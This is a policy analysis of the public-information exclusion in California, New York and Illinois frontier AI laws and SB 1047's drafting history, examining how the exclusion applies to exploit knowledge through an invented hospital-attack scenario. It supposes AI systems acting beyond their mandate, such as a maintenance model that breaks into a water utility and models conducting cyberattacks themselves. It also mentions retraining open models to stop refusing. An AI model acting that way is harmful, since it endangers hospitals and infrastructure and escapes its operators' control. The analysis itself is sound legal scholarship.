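# The public-information exclusion in frontier AI laws and its application to exploit knowledge

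## What the laws exclude and what exploit knowledge is

Frontier AI laws place duties on companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California enacted the first, SB 53, in September 2025. It is a pared-down successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois enacted the third law on July 6, 2026. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

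Each law centres on a harm definition, the list of catastrophic outcomes on which the developer's duties depend. The California act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have played a part in one of these ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting with no meaningful human supervision, either in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This report calls the wording on cyberattacks the cyber clause. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same list, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety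 Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition as virtually identical.

Under SB 53 a large developer must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does about such a model. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. If a catastrophic risk results in harm, the developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it (New York allows 72 hours). California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish or report, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. The act sets no penalty for the catastrophe itself. Nearly all of these duties cover only risks that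 meet the act's definition of catastrophic risk. The main exceptions are deaths and injuries from loss of control of a model, or from tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which a developer must report in any case.

Under the public-information exclusion in all three laws, a risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that the model outputs and that is also publicly accessible, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). The Illinois General Assembly copied the exclusion word for word from the earlier acts. The exclusion is appealing because it is hard to see why a developer should answer for the result when its model recites what any library or search engine would have supplied.

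For cyber harm, though, the exclusion is worrying because much of what people know about breaking into computers has been deliberately made public. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have already found and exploited software flaws that nobody had known about. The exclusion does not obviously apply to those cases, since an unknown flaw is not public information. But attackers also use flaws that vendors disclosed months or years earlier, on machines whose owners never installed the fix. If a model helps with such an attack, its developer can argue that the dangerous information was already public. A reading generous to developers could exclude most of what the cyber clause was meant to cover.

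Such a gap may come to matter more. On November 18, 2026, Newsom proposed giving California emergency shutdown authority over AI, along with baseline safety standards and mandatory third-party oversight, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). If those powers use the same definition, an excluded risk would fall outside them as well as being left out of disclosures.

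### From a flaw to an intrusion

The scope of the exclusion depends on what counts as "information". Exploit knowledge ranges from a description of a software flaw to working code that uses it. An invented example helps distinguish the levels of knowledge. A company called Tarn sells Larkspur, a file-sharing server that hospitals and law firms run. A programming mistake in Larkspur lets a stranger on the internet take over the server without a password.

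Exploit knowledge starts with a **flaw**, which security people call a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability, roughly, as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A researcher finds the flaw and tells Tarn privately. The flaw is a zero-day until Tarn knows of it and has fixed it. The finder and vendor commonly agree on an embargo, a period of silence while the vendor works on a fix. Nothing is public yet, although criminals or an intelligence service may have found the same flaw on their own.

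The flaw next receives a **catalogue number**. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, sponsored by the US government, keeps a worldwide list of disclosed flaws and authorises vendors, open-source projects, researchers and national response teams to assign the numbers. The organisation best placed to judge, often the vendor, gets the first chance to assign one. A number can be assigned during the embargo, but its entry then reads only "reserved", and if nobody ever discloses the flaw, the assigning body has to reject the number. The CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe a published entry as an identifier, a brief description and references to other reports. Ideally, the description names the affected versions, the type of flaw, the access an attacker needs and the parts of the code involved, which gives a fair hint about where to look. The US National Vulnerability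 Database adds a severity score and information on fixes.

The **advisory** is the notice that tells customers what is wrong. Tarn would post one on its website, usually with a severity rating and instructions for updating. The researcher might announce the flaw on a blog or mailing list, and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between finders and vendors, might publish its own note. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* stresses how much these notices vary. Some only warn that a product has a problem, while others include an example of an attack.

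Tarn publishes the **patch**, the corrected version of the program, at about the same time. A patch also discloses the flaw, whether or not the vendor intends it to. Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues (2026), in *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, interviewed 16 people who write exploit code, and one of them described comparing old and new versions of a product to work out what the vendor had repaired. Sometimes a single changed line reveals the flaw. Some vendors fix a flaw without mentioning it, but this mostly keeps administrators from learning about it, because anyone skilled enough to compare the two versions can still find what changed.

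Days or months later, the researcher may publish a **technical write-up** that explains why the Larkspur code fails and why the failure gives an outsider control. Write-ups are meant to be public and appear on company blogs and at conferences. Not every flaw gets one, and a reader still needs skill to turn the explanation into a program.

**Proof-of-concept code** is a program that shows the flaw can be used. Al Alsadi and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much the program must do. For some, making Larkspur crash would be enough. One accepted only automated code that anyone can run with the same result, and another's ideal was a tool that needs only the target's address. With sixteen interviewees, recruited largely through professional networks, the study can't establish how common each view is, but it does show that "a proof of concept is public" doesn't specify how much of the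 attack is public. Anyone can download much of this code from GitHub, the archive Exploit-DB or its authors' own websites.

A **reliable exploit** works every time, on the versions and configurations that organisations run, without bringing the server down. Turning a rough demonstration into a reliable exploit can be most of the work. Both criminals and testers who break into systems with the owner's permission want such code. People who write it often keep it private or sell it, and one interviewee said he releases his only after a year or two, "when everything is fixed".

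Some exploits become a **module in a public attack tool**. Penetration testers, who do those authorised break-ins, use free frameworks such as Metasploit, whose maintainers package exploits behind a common set of menus and commands. If somebody contributes a Larkspur module, users can exploit the flaw without understanding it. Most flaws never reach this step. For those that do, the public has about as much information about exploiting them as it could have without an actual attack.

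The last step is a **whole intrusion**, in which an attacker picks a hospital that still runs the old Larkspur, gets in, finds the important systems, and steals data or stops the hospital from working. Public reports describe the general techniques, often in detail, but no public source contains the plan for a particular hospital, because the attacker works out part of it only during the attack. A model that carries out an intrusion supplies decisions and actions as well as information, and it is much less clear what it would mean for those to be publicly accessible already.

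### Why security researchers publish

This much openness helps get flaws patched, though it can look reckless to an outsider. For the hospital's administrators, installing a patch means work and perhaps an hour without the server. CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* observes that defenders often avoid patching unless they see a good reason, and that knowing a flaw exists often prompts them to act. Scanning tools also depend on publication. Many organisations use them to find unpatched software, and many of the tools draw on the National Vulnerability Database, which relies largely on CVE numbers. If Tarn fixes Larkspur without requesting a CVE number, the hospital's scanner may never flag the old version.

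Few people in the field dispute these reasons for publishing the number, the advisory and the patch. Publishing attack code is more contentious. Its defenders, including Richard Gold of the security firm Digital Shadows, who spoke to the news site Threatpost in 2020, argue that the code can settle whether a particular server is vulnerable, while version numbers cannot. In an informal Threatpost poll, summarised in Slashdot's *Do Proof-of-Concept Exploits Do More Harm Than Good?*, almost 60 percent of 230 respondents favoured publishing such code even for zero-days, and up to 38 percent were against. The poll is weak evidence about the profession, but it suggests that neither position is fringe.

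Publication also puts pressure on vendors. One developer interviewed by Al Alsadi and colleagues reported a flaw to Microsoft, felt ignored and published his code online. He said a patch arrived three days later. Another tried to warn a maker of smart lights and was told to go away. The researchers conclude that a vendor's responsiveness is the main influence on whether and how these developers disclose flaws.

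The CVE Program concedes that any public discussion of a flaw may help an attacker, but holds that the benefits are greater. Al Alsadi and colleagues cite a case in which attackers were using a published proof of concept within 22 minutes. According to SC Media's commentary *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, attackers in December 2025 used public code for React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used web technology, to target more than 50 organisations within hours. One of the interviewees stepped back from the work after attackers obtained an exploit he had helped to write and used it against several organisations.

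The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the vendor announce the flaw together on an agreed date. CERT/CC favours this approach and notes that such announcements typically leave out the proof of concept to slow attackers. CERT/CC also accepts that a flaw that could endanger lives may have to stay secret until most vulnerable systems are patched or retired, provided there is no sign that attackers know of it.

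What the public knows about a given flaw therefore depends on a series of individual decisions that are only loosely related to how dangerous the flaw is. Under a legal test of public availability, two equally serious flaws could fall on different sides of the exclusion because only one of the vendors answered its email. A flaw's status under the test can also change within hours if somebody uploads a file.

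### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

People who assess AI models for danger ask a related question about **uplift**, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. If a technician would need three weeks to turn the Larkspur advisory into a reliable exploit without a model, but only two days with one, the difference is uplift.

The **baseline** is what the technician is assumed to have during those three weeks. It might be a search engine, public attack tools, an experienced colleague, or last year's AI models. The more help the baseline includes, the smaller the measured uplift.

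**Marginal risk** is the risk a model adds beyond what existing technology already creates. It depends on uplift, on how many people would misuse the model's help, and on how many hospitals still run the old Larkspur.

The public-information exclusion partly resembles an assessment of uplift in which the baseline includes public sources but not other foundation models. However, the exclusion compares pieces of information, whereas uplift compares what people can do. A model that gathers scattered public facts about Larkspur and explains them to a beginner may give that beginner a great deal of uplift, even if every sentence it produces was already public.

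## How SB 1047's test for public information was written and rewritten

The drafters of SB 1047 replaced its original test of uplift with a test of information. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions between then and its final passage at the end of August. Over those months the drafters tried three ways of discounting harm that people could have caused without a powerful model.

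The wording of the exclusion mattered more under SB 1047 than it does under SB 53, which mostly requires developers to disclose information. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". From 2026, it would also have required them to hire an outside auditor every year. Covered models were mainly those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Harm outside the definition of critical harm could not have triggered the ban on release, so the exclusion would have affected which models a company could release.

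### March: harder to do without the model

The March 20 version did not mention public information. It relied on the term "hazardous capability", meaning that someone could use a covered model to enable one of several listed harms. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the harm also had to be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The list's single-line cyber clause covered at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

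This is a counterfactual test. To apply it, a developer has to estimate how much harder the attack would be for the same attacker without the model, which is very close to measuring uplift. Whether the model provides secret or public information matters only because public sources make the attack easier without the model.

The wording also set the baseline as an attacker without access to "a covered model", which means any covered model, not just the one under assessment. A developer therefore could not have defended its product by pointing out that a competitor's covered model already gave the same help. The baseline attacker could still use everything else, including search engines, free attack tools, hired experts and AI models too small for the bill to cover.

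The drafters did not define "significantly" or specify whose difficulty counted. An untrained teenager would find nearly all attacks harder without a model, but an intelligence service would find few of them much harder.

The test determined whether most of the bill's safeguards applied to a model. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety. If it could, it certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from those safeguards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. This was a fair objection to a counterfactual test in particular, because the developer would have had to estimate the difference between two situations when it could observe only one.

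By the California Legislature's June 5 version, the baseline had become an attacker with no access to a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". The limited duty exemption was the new name for the status a developer could claim after judging its model free of hazardous capabilities. An attacker could therefore be presumed to have exempt models, as well as search engines and small models. This made some sense, because attackers can already use a model that is open to everyone. But each exempt model could raise the baseline for the next one, so a series of small improvements might never have included a single "significant" step. The required safety margin would have limited this effect to some extent.

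### June: the robot and the knife

The Assembly's privacy committee took up the bill on June 18 and replaced the test. In its analysis, the committee treated the words "significantly more difficult" as a badly drafted exemption hidden in the definition (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). It wrote that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife".

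The example is a little odd for this bill, because the June 5 text required $500 million of damage from autonomous conduct, and a stabbing robot would be unlikely to cause that much. But the logic is sound. A counterfactual test suits misuse, where a person already wants to do harm and the question is how much the model helps, but not a system that acts on its own. The robot's maker may never have wanted to stab anyone, so it is irrelevant that he could have done it by hand.

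The same problem arises with computers. Suppose a model assigned routine maintenance breaks into a water utility through an old, well-known flaw and shuts down the pumps. Under the March wording, its developer could have argued that any competent criminal could have done the same. That may be true, but the attack happened without any criminal deciding to carry it out.

Wiener and the sponsors told the committee that they had intended a much narrower exemption, for information that a model could provide but that "could easily be found elsewhere", for example online.

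The committee rewrote the exemption to match, so that critical harm did not include harm from "information that a covered model outputs if the information is otherwise publicly accessible". The bill now plainly covered the robot, which does its damage with a knife rather than by providing information, and it also covered the model at the water utility.

The committee described this as narrowing the exemption, which is accurate for conduct, but the change could widen the exemption for information. The March wording counted a model's help in gathering and explaining public facts for a beginner if that help made the attack much easier. Under the June wording, the developer could reply that every fact was already public. The sponsors had spoken of what people could *easily* find, but the amendment contained no wording about difficulty.

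The committee could have kept the counterfactual test for misuse and dropped it only for autonomous conduct, but its analysis does not discuss that option. The analysis calls the replacement "imperfect" and names two defects.

One defect was that advanced AI would in effect inherit protections that the internet has under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. Section 230 generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what somebody else wrote. If a forum member posts a guide to breaking into power stations, victims can usually sue the member but not the forum. There are exceptions, including one for federal crimes.

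The committee did not explain the connection, but it was probably that the amendment would have given the developer something like the forum's immunity, even though the developer was not merely hosting other people's words. A model that reproduces the guide composes its own output, and in 2024 it was far from settled whether Section 230 protected such output. Under the amendment, the developer would hardly have needed that protection. Once the guide was on the forum, the harm it enabled would have fallen outside SB 1047, whether the reader got the guide from the forum or from the model.

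The amendment's other defect was that it made no allowance for online information that came from another advanced AI. Suppose one company's model writes an attack program and a user uploads it to GitHub. If a second company's model writes the same program a week later, that company could point to the upload and claim the exclusion. The first company could do the same the next time its own model produced the program.

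According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the hearing and agreed to keep working on the open points. One of the open points the committee listed was a narrow exemption for a model's ability to produce information.

### August: an ordinary person and other sources

The final text excluded harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person from sources other than a covered model". It treated derivatives of covered models, such as copies and lightly retrained versions, the same as the originals.

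The words about an ordinary person date from August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists them among the changes Wiener had just made. Nathan Calvin, who wrote it, was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so this is an insider's account of what the drafters intended. He wrote that information accessible only to people with highly specialised skills should not count as public. His example was a model that combines obscure virology papers to create a bioweapon, which the bill was meant to cover even though anyone may read the papers.

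The words about other sources were added sometime between the committee's text of June 18 and the California Legislature's version of August 22. LexBlog reported that the last floor amendments seemed to affect only the membership of an oversight board, so the words were probably in place by August 19. Calvin does not mention them among the August changes, which is weak evidence that they were added earlier, on June 20 or July 3, because his overview covers only selected changes.

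The phrase about other sources was meant to fix the problem of AI-made information, and it works well in the simplest case. A developer could not have defended its model by showing that a rival's covered model gave the same answer. But the phrase left two gaps. First, if a user posted a model's attack program on GitHub, an ordinary person could get it there, and a court would have had to decide whether the "source" was GitHub or the model. The committee had worried about this case. Second, models below the bill's thresholds still counted as public sources. SB 53 later closed this second gap by referring to foundation models of any size.

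The words "reasonably" and "ordinary person" addressed neither of the committee's criticisms. They made the test depend again on how easily information could be accessed, as it had until June, but critics and supporters went on to argue about what an ordinary person can find.

The drafters never fixed the Section 230 defect. The August wording narrowed what a developer could call public, but it protected the developer just as fully for material that still qualified. It is hard to see how the drafters could have removed this protection while keeping the exclusion, since the sponsors' stated purpose was to excuse a model for repeating what is easy to find.

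Part of the March test also returned through the definition's wording on causation. The final definition covered only harm that a model "caused or materially enabled", where the June text had "caused or enabled". It also excluded harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who turns a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch. The original developer would not be responsible, because its model had made no real difference.

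That left the bill with two requirements where the March version had one. The model's contribution had to matter, and it had to be something other than easily found information. Because the exclusion referred to harm "materially enabled by information", it could excuse a developer even when the model's help had mattered a good deal, which the March wording did not allow.

### Precise instructions and conduct

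The cyber clause changed over the same months. In June the committee's version covered mass casualties or $500 million of damage resulting from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, with no limit on how the model contributed. The final clause applied only to a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" such attacks. This wording, like the phrase about other sources, entered the bill between June 18 and August 22. The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would debilitate security, the economy, public health or safety in California.

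A good deal of help falls between those two routes. A model might choose the targets, write a convincing email to a hospital's receptionist, or explain in general terms how ransomware gangs work. None of this is clearly a "precise instruction" for an attack, and the model does not conduct the attack. If a person runs exploit code that a model wrote, the person conducts the attack, so the clause covers the code only if it counts as instructions. It probably does, at least when it comes with directions for use, because a working program is about as precise as instructions can be.

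The exclusion applied to information that a model output, including instructions. Instructions therefore counted under the cyber clause only if they were not already publicly accessible. General advice was too vague for the clause, and the most precise instructions, such as a finished exploit in a free attack tool, were often already public. As applied to instructions, the clause therefore mainly covered cases in which a model supplied precision that public sources lacked, for example by turning a security advisory into a reliable exploit.

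Whether a technique is public matters only when the complaint is that a model taught it to someone, not when the model itself does harm by using it. If a model scans a hospital's network, breaks into a server and encrypts the patient records, the fact that it used only techniques from textbooks doesn't excuse the attack, just as learning lock-picking from a library book doesn't excuse a burglary.

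A determined lawyer could still try to argue that an attack by a language model is just a long series of publicly accessible outputs. Everything a model does begins as output, including the commands it sends to a server, and those commands may appear in any manual. The bill also defined artificial intelligence by its ability to generate "outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments".

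The argument is not strong. The exclusion covered only information, which the drafters treated as one kind of output among others. Treating commands as information would also have exempted the stabbing robot, even though the committee had changed the wording so that the bill would cover it. The final bill directed courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, which weighs against reading an exclusion broadly. The particular sequence of commands that takes an intruder through one hospital's network is also usually not public. The developer's best case would be a model that runs a published exploit, unchanged, against a server the user has picked.

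Conduct could also meet the definition under a separate paragraph, which covered mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. Under this paragraph, the targets did not have to be critical infrastructure.

The result is a sharp line between cases that may differ very little. A model can print an exploit for a user to run, or it can run the same exploit itself through a connected tool. A hospital attacked with it suffers the same damage either way, but the developer could invoke the exclusion in the first case and mostly could not in the second. The distinction has some justification because a model that acts also replaces the skill and persistence of a human operator, though it replaces very little of either when the user would only have to paste the code and press a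 key.

### One request under the three tests

Larkspur, the invented file-sharing server, illustrates how much the wording matters. Its vendor, Tarn, has published an advisory and a patch for a serious flaw. A researcher has posted code that crashes unpatched servers, but nobody has published a program that gives an outsider control of one.

A technician asks a covered model for such a program and directions for running it, and the model supplies both. He uses them to attack dozens of California hospitals that never installed the patch. The attacks cause more than $500 million in damage, and the hospitals together count as critical infrastructure.

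Under the March test, the developer has to consider how much harder this would be without a covered model. The March wording probably covers the harm, unless a model below the threshold would have done nearly as well. As before, the model cuts the technician's work from three weeks to two days, and the developer might call that a convenience because a patient criminal would succeed anyway. But the test concerned the model's capability in general, and other users would include people who could never have written the program themselves and so could not have carried out the attack without the model.

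Under the June test, how long the technician would have needed no longer matters. The dispute is now about what "the information" means. The exclusion applies if it means the flaw and the way to trigger it, which the advisory, the patch and the crash code had made public, but not if it means the finished program, which nobody had published. The committee's wording does not indicate which reading is correct. The developer could reasonably argue that its model had only worked out the consequences of public facts.

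The August test weakens that argument. An ordinary person cannot get from a patch to a reliable exploit, so the program is hard to call reasonably accessible, even if an expert could have derived it. The directions are precise enough to satisfy the cyber clause. The developer could make one new argument: the program works on any Larkspur server, including those of law firms, and so is not an instruction for attacking *critical infrastructure*. That would be hard to sustain if the technician had mentioned hospitals in his request.

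Small changes in the facts move the outcome, and they move it differently under each wording:

| Change in the facts | March | June | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user has already posted a working exploit that another covered model wrote | Probably not covered, since anyone can download it | Excluded | Disputed, because the source could be the website or the model |
| A free attack tool already includes a Larkspur module | Probably not covered, unless beginners still need the model's help | Excluded | Excluded if an ordinary person could find the module |
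| The tool includes the module, and the model carries out the attack itself | Doubtful, for the same reason as the robot | Covered | Covered |

The loss of the March test matters most for the attack tool. The tool is public, but a beginner may not know which module to choose, how to find vulnerable hospitals or what to do when the first attempt fails. A model that talks him through these steps could make the attack significantly easier, even if he could have looked up nearly everything it told him. The March wording could have covered that help, while the August wording would have covered it only if the combined guidance counted as new information.

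Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, citing concerns about which models it covered, according to Foley & Lardner (2024).

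## The argument over what an ordinary person can find

In the weeks before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill's supporters and critics argued about how much the final exclusion would excuse. They disagreed mainly about whether information is public as soon as anyone can obtain it, or only once an ordinary person can also use it.

The difference is large for exploit knowledge. Suppose a researcher has posted on her company's blog a technical write-up of the flaw in Larkspur, the invented file-sharing server. A warehouse clerk with no training can download it but can't follow it. He asks a covered model to explain it and, after several evenings of questions, has directions precise enough to attack hospitals that never installed the patch. The hospitals lose more than $500 million. Nearly everything the model told him was in the write-up or in a textbook.

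### Marginal risk and search engines

*SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the sponsors' plain-language guide, describes the exclusion as limiting the bill to marginal risk. Under this reading, the bill would not have covered "bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable".

The two tests give different results in the clerk's case. The model added a great deal of risk, because he would have made no progress without it, so the harm counts under a marginal-risk test. The harm is excluded if the test is what a search engine can find, because the write-up is probably the first result.

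The bill separately requires that the developer's own conduct matter to the harm. According to the guide, judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same harm anyway. The clerk could not have, but that would not have helped the state if a court had already decided that he relied on public information.

The guide mentions cyberattacks only where a model provides precise instructions, and leaves out attacks that a model carries out itself. Anyone who relied on the guide could have concluded that the exclusion might apply to everything the cyber clause covered, which was not true of the bill's text.

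### How much cheaper the attack has to get

In *My takes on SB-1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, leogao (2024) tried to put rough numbers on the model's contribution and explained why he had signed a letter supporting the bill. He had read the full text and checked the terms "reasonable care" and "materially contribute" with a law professor whom one of the sponsors had recommended.

He took material contribution to mean that the harm would not have happened without the model, and he imagined a terrorist building a bioweapon. If the model gives the same advice as Google, the harm doesn't count. If it halves the terrorist's costs, the harm probably still doesn't count, because a determined terrorist would pay double. The harm probably does count if the model cuts those costs a hundredfold, or if it gives advice that the terrorist could not have bought because every human expert refused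 on moral grounds to help.

Only the first of these cases is really about the exclusion. The rest concern how much the model's help mattered.

The scale also doesn't cover a wide range of savings in the middle. Cutting a trained technician's work on Larkspur from three weeks to two days is roughly a tenfold saving, and leogao gave no view on savings of that size. The clerk is even harder to place on the scale, because his alternative was years of study or hiring somebody.

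The reasoning about the determined terrorist fits cyberattacks less well than bioweapons. Many attackers break into computers for money, and halving the cost of an attack makes more targets profitable. The same attacker can also hit twice as many hospitals with the same effort. SB 1047's cyber clause counted damage from a series of attacks, so a modest saving on each one could have pushed the total past the $500 million threshold.

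### Accessible or known

One commenter objected that leogao had misdescribed the exclusion by writing that publicly accessible information didn't count, when the bill exempted only information reasonably accessible to an "ordinary person". In tort law, the law of civil wrongs, the commenter said, this person seems to know little more than that ice makes roads slippery. Much of what programmers consider basic would be beyond such a person, so a developer could be liable because its model had explained public material too well.

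leogao more or less agreed. If jargon had kept an ordinary person from finding out how to make a bioweapon, and the model explained the jargon, he thought the exclusion should not settle the matter. The next step would be to ask whether the harm would have happened anyway. If the attacker could cheaply have hired an expert without scruples, the model's translation of the jargon probably made no material contribution.

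The critic answered that this conceded the point, and that anyone who defended the bill by saying public information could never bring liability was wrong about it. The criticism was fair, since the original post had left out the ordinary person.

Another commenter defended the bill by noting that its text said "accessible", not "known". Nearly anyone can look up the boiling point of ethanol, though few people know it. The commenter added that models too small for the bill to cover already made almost all existing knowledge available to ordinary people, so for a harm to count, a covered model would almost have to do "novel intellectual labor" on which the harm depended.

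Oddly, the bill's defender offered the reading most generous to developers to make the bill look mild, while its critic offered the strictest reading to make it look dangerous.

The defender was right that the critic had misread the wording by confusing what people know with what they can find. But that correction does not decide the clerk's case. He has access to the document, but it is less clear whether he has access to the information in it if he cannot understand it, just as owning a book in Finnish does not give most people access to what it says.

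Courts usually try to give every phrase in a statute some effect, and the words "by an ordinary person" would have had very little if downloading were enough, because an ordinary person can download nearly anything on the open web that an expert can. Calvin's account of the August amendments also suggests that downloading is not enough, since his example of material that should not count as public was a set of virology papers that anyone may read. So the critic was probably right that explaining the write-up could have brought the harm within the definition, though not for the reason the critic gave.

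The defender's other argument is harder to answer. If a smaller model would have explained the write-up just as well, the clerk could have gotten the information in a form he could use without using a covered model.

### Older models as a public source

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already read the clause this way in *Guide to SB 1047* (2024). He wrote that information counted only if nobody could have got it from sources other than covered models, and he gave "everything that exists today" as his example of those other sources. He exaggerated slightly, because elsewhere in the guide he allowed that one or two existing models might have cost more than $100 million and so might be covered.

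The wording supports him, since the drafters would not have needed to rule out covered models as public sources if no model could be one. In a separate discussion of the bill, one commenter thought it obvious that the exclusion included information from models the bill did not cover and that many ordinary people routinely use.

On this reading, the baseline would have risen over time. The drafters had added the $100 million threshold for covered models in June, and Zvi complained about it at the time in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024). He argued that uncovered models would keep getting stronger because computing gets cheaper and developers learn to get more out of it. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10²⁶ operations, the bill's computing threshold, already cost about $70 million, or $110 million on older rented chips.

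Zvi's complaint was about which developers would have duties. Combined with the exclusion, the dollar figure would also have reduced the duties of developers who remained covered. Suppose that in 2025 no uncovered model can teach the clerk to use the Larkspur write-up, so a covered model's help counts. In 2027 a company releases an uncovered model that cost $90 million and teaches equally well. The covered model's explanation now falls outside the definition because the same explanation is available from an uncovered source, even though the hospitals are no safer than before.

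Because the bill used the cost at the start of training, the 2025 model would have stayed covered permanently. Its answers could never have made anything public, even though those of the cheaper equivalent model could have done so immediately. From 2027, a state agency could also have raised the computing threshold, presumably to spare developers of weaker models the paperwork, but every model this exempted would have become another possible public source.

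Zvi liked a moving baseline. He approved when the June 5 text changed the comparison to an attacker who already had exempt models, which he described as comparing a model with "anything short of state of the art."

How fast the baseline rose would have depended on what uncovered models explained when asked. The clerk could learn little about attacks from a model that refuses to discuss them, unless he could get around the refusal. But anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, and people retrain some of them to stop refusing. An ordinary person could use one of these if somebody put it on a website with a chat window, so releasing one permissive model could have made more information public than releasing ten cautious ones.

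It was also unclear whether information had to exist already, or whether it was enough that a model not covered by the law would produce it when asked. Commenters debated this using deepfakes as an example. One argued that a fake image of a particular person was not "accessible" merely because an older model could make one. The commenter said bomb instructions were different because they were already in other sources, so a model that summarised them was not inventing anything. The objection was that, strictly speaking, almost nothing interesting that a model writes has existed before.

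The first commenter's distinction also applies to software. Explaining the write-up is like summarising the bomb instructions, so the exclusion would protect the developer of the model the clerk used. A working Larkspur exploit that nobody had yet written is more like the deepfake, so the harm would count even if an older model could also have written it. This distinction is workable, but it exempts the help that made the clerk dangerous, which was turning a text he could not use into one he could.

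Some opponents feared that Meta would have to answer for whatever people did with modified copies of Llama, its open-weight model. Zvi also offered a broader defence for developers here, replying that the harm had to be something "the hacker could not have done anyway using other means". He dismissed comparisons with VSCode, a popular code editor that also helps people hack. His test protects Meta if the hacker is skilled enough to do nearly everything by other means. The clerk has hardly any other means, and the bill did not specify whether a court should have the clerk or the skilled hacker in mind.

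### The teacher on video

The critic on LessWrong also thought the strict reading was unjust, and compared a language model to a brilliant bioengineering teacher who posts videos. Students love the videos and some go on to found companies, but one viewer uses what he learned to make a weapon and kills some people. The critic argued that the teacher wouldn't be liable, because free-speech norms are strong, but that if a language model had taught the same people, its developer would be liable under a law like SB 1047. The critic likened this to tolerating deaths from coal pollution while holding nuclear plants to absurd standards.

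The comparison overstates what the bill would have done. The bill's definition of critical harm required mass casualties or $500 million in damage, so killing "some people" would not have been enough. Even a critical harm would not have made the developer automatically liable, because the bill required reasonable care, which leogao explained as weighing costs and benefits as a reasonable person would. A developer that had tested its model thoroughly, or whose model did far more good than harm, might have had a sound defence.

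The comparison is also partly self-defeating. If the teacher's videos are clear enough for an ordinary person to follow, the information is accessible to an ordinary person from a source other than a covered model, so a model that gives the same lesson falls under the exclusion. In the Larkspur case, a clear enough video about the write-up would excuse the developer whose model tutored the clerk, even if the clerk never saw the video.

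One commenter mischievously concluded that people should publish all sorts of useful but potentially harmful knowledge, explained clearly enough for any ordinary person to understand. A developer could have widened its own exclusion this way by commissioning beginners' guides to well-known flaws, which would have looked like public education.

The bill's defender replied that a model is not much like a teacher on video, because it gives private lessons. The defender argued that a court would severely punish a human tutor who helped someone design a bioweapon on request and then helped plan its release. That is surely right, but it changes the example, because the critic's teacher had no idea what the viewer was planning. The clerk's case falls somewhere between the two. He asked how a published flaw worked, which a student or a hospital's own administrator would also ask, and his questions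 became suspicious only towards the end.

The defender also argued from experience that laypeople do not, as a rule, watch videos and then carry out mass-casualty attacks, and could think of no layperson who had done so without experts to help with the hard parts. Computers had perhaps once been an exception, because relative amateurs probably wrote some of the early viruses that did a lot of damage. But the defender thought that by 2024, anyone who wanted to do the same would have to learn so much first that they would no longer be a layperson.

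If that is right, hospitals were safe from people like the clerk because the learning took years. A model that shortens it to a few evenings removes that protection, and it can do so without revealing anything secret.

### What a human expert could supply

Another commenter wanted a much wider exclusion and argued that the ordinary-person test would in effect have allowed companies to release only models that were impossible to misuse or not very good. Ordinary people can't write viruses, the commenter reasoned, so a competent coding model could always give them something they lacked, and plenty of software was insecure enough for such a model to cause more than $500 million in damage.

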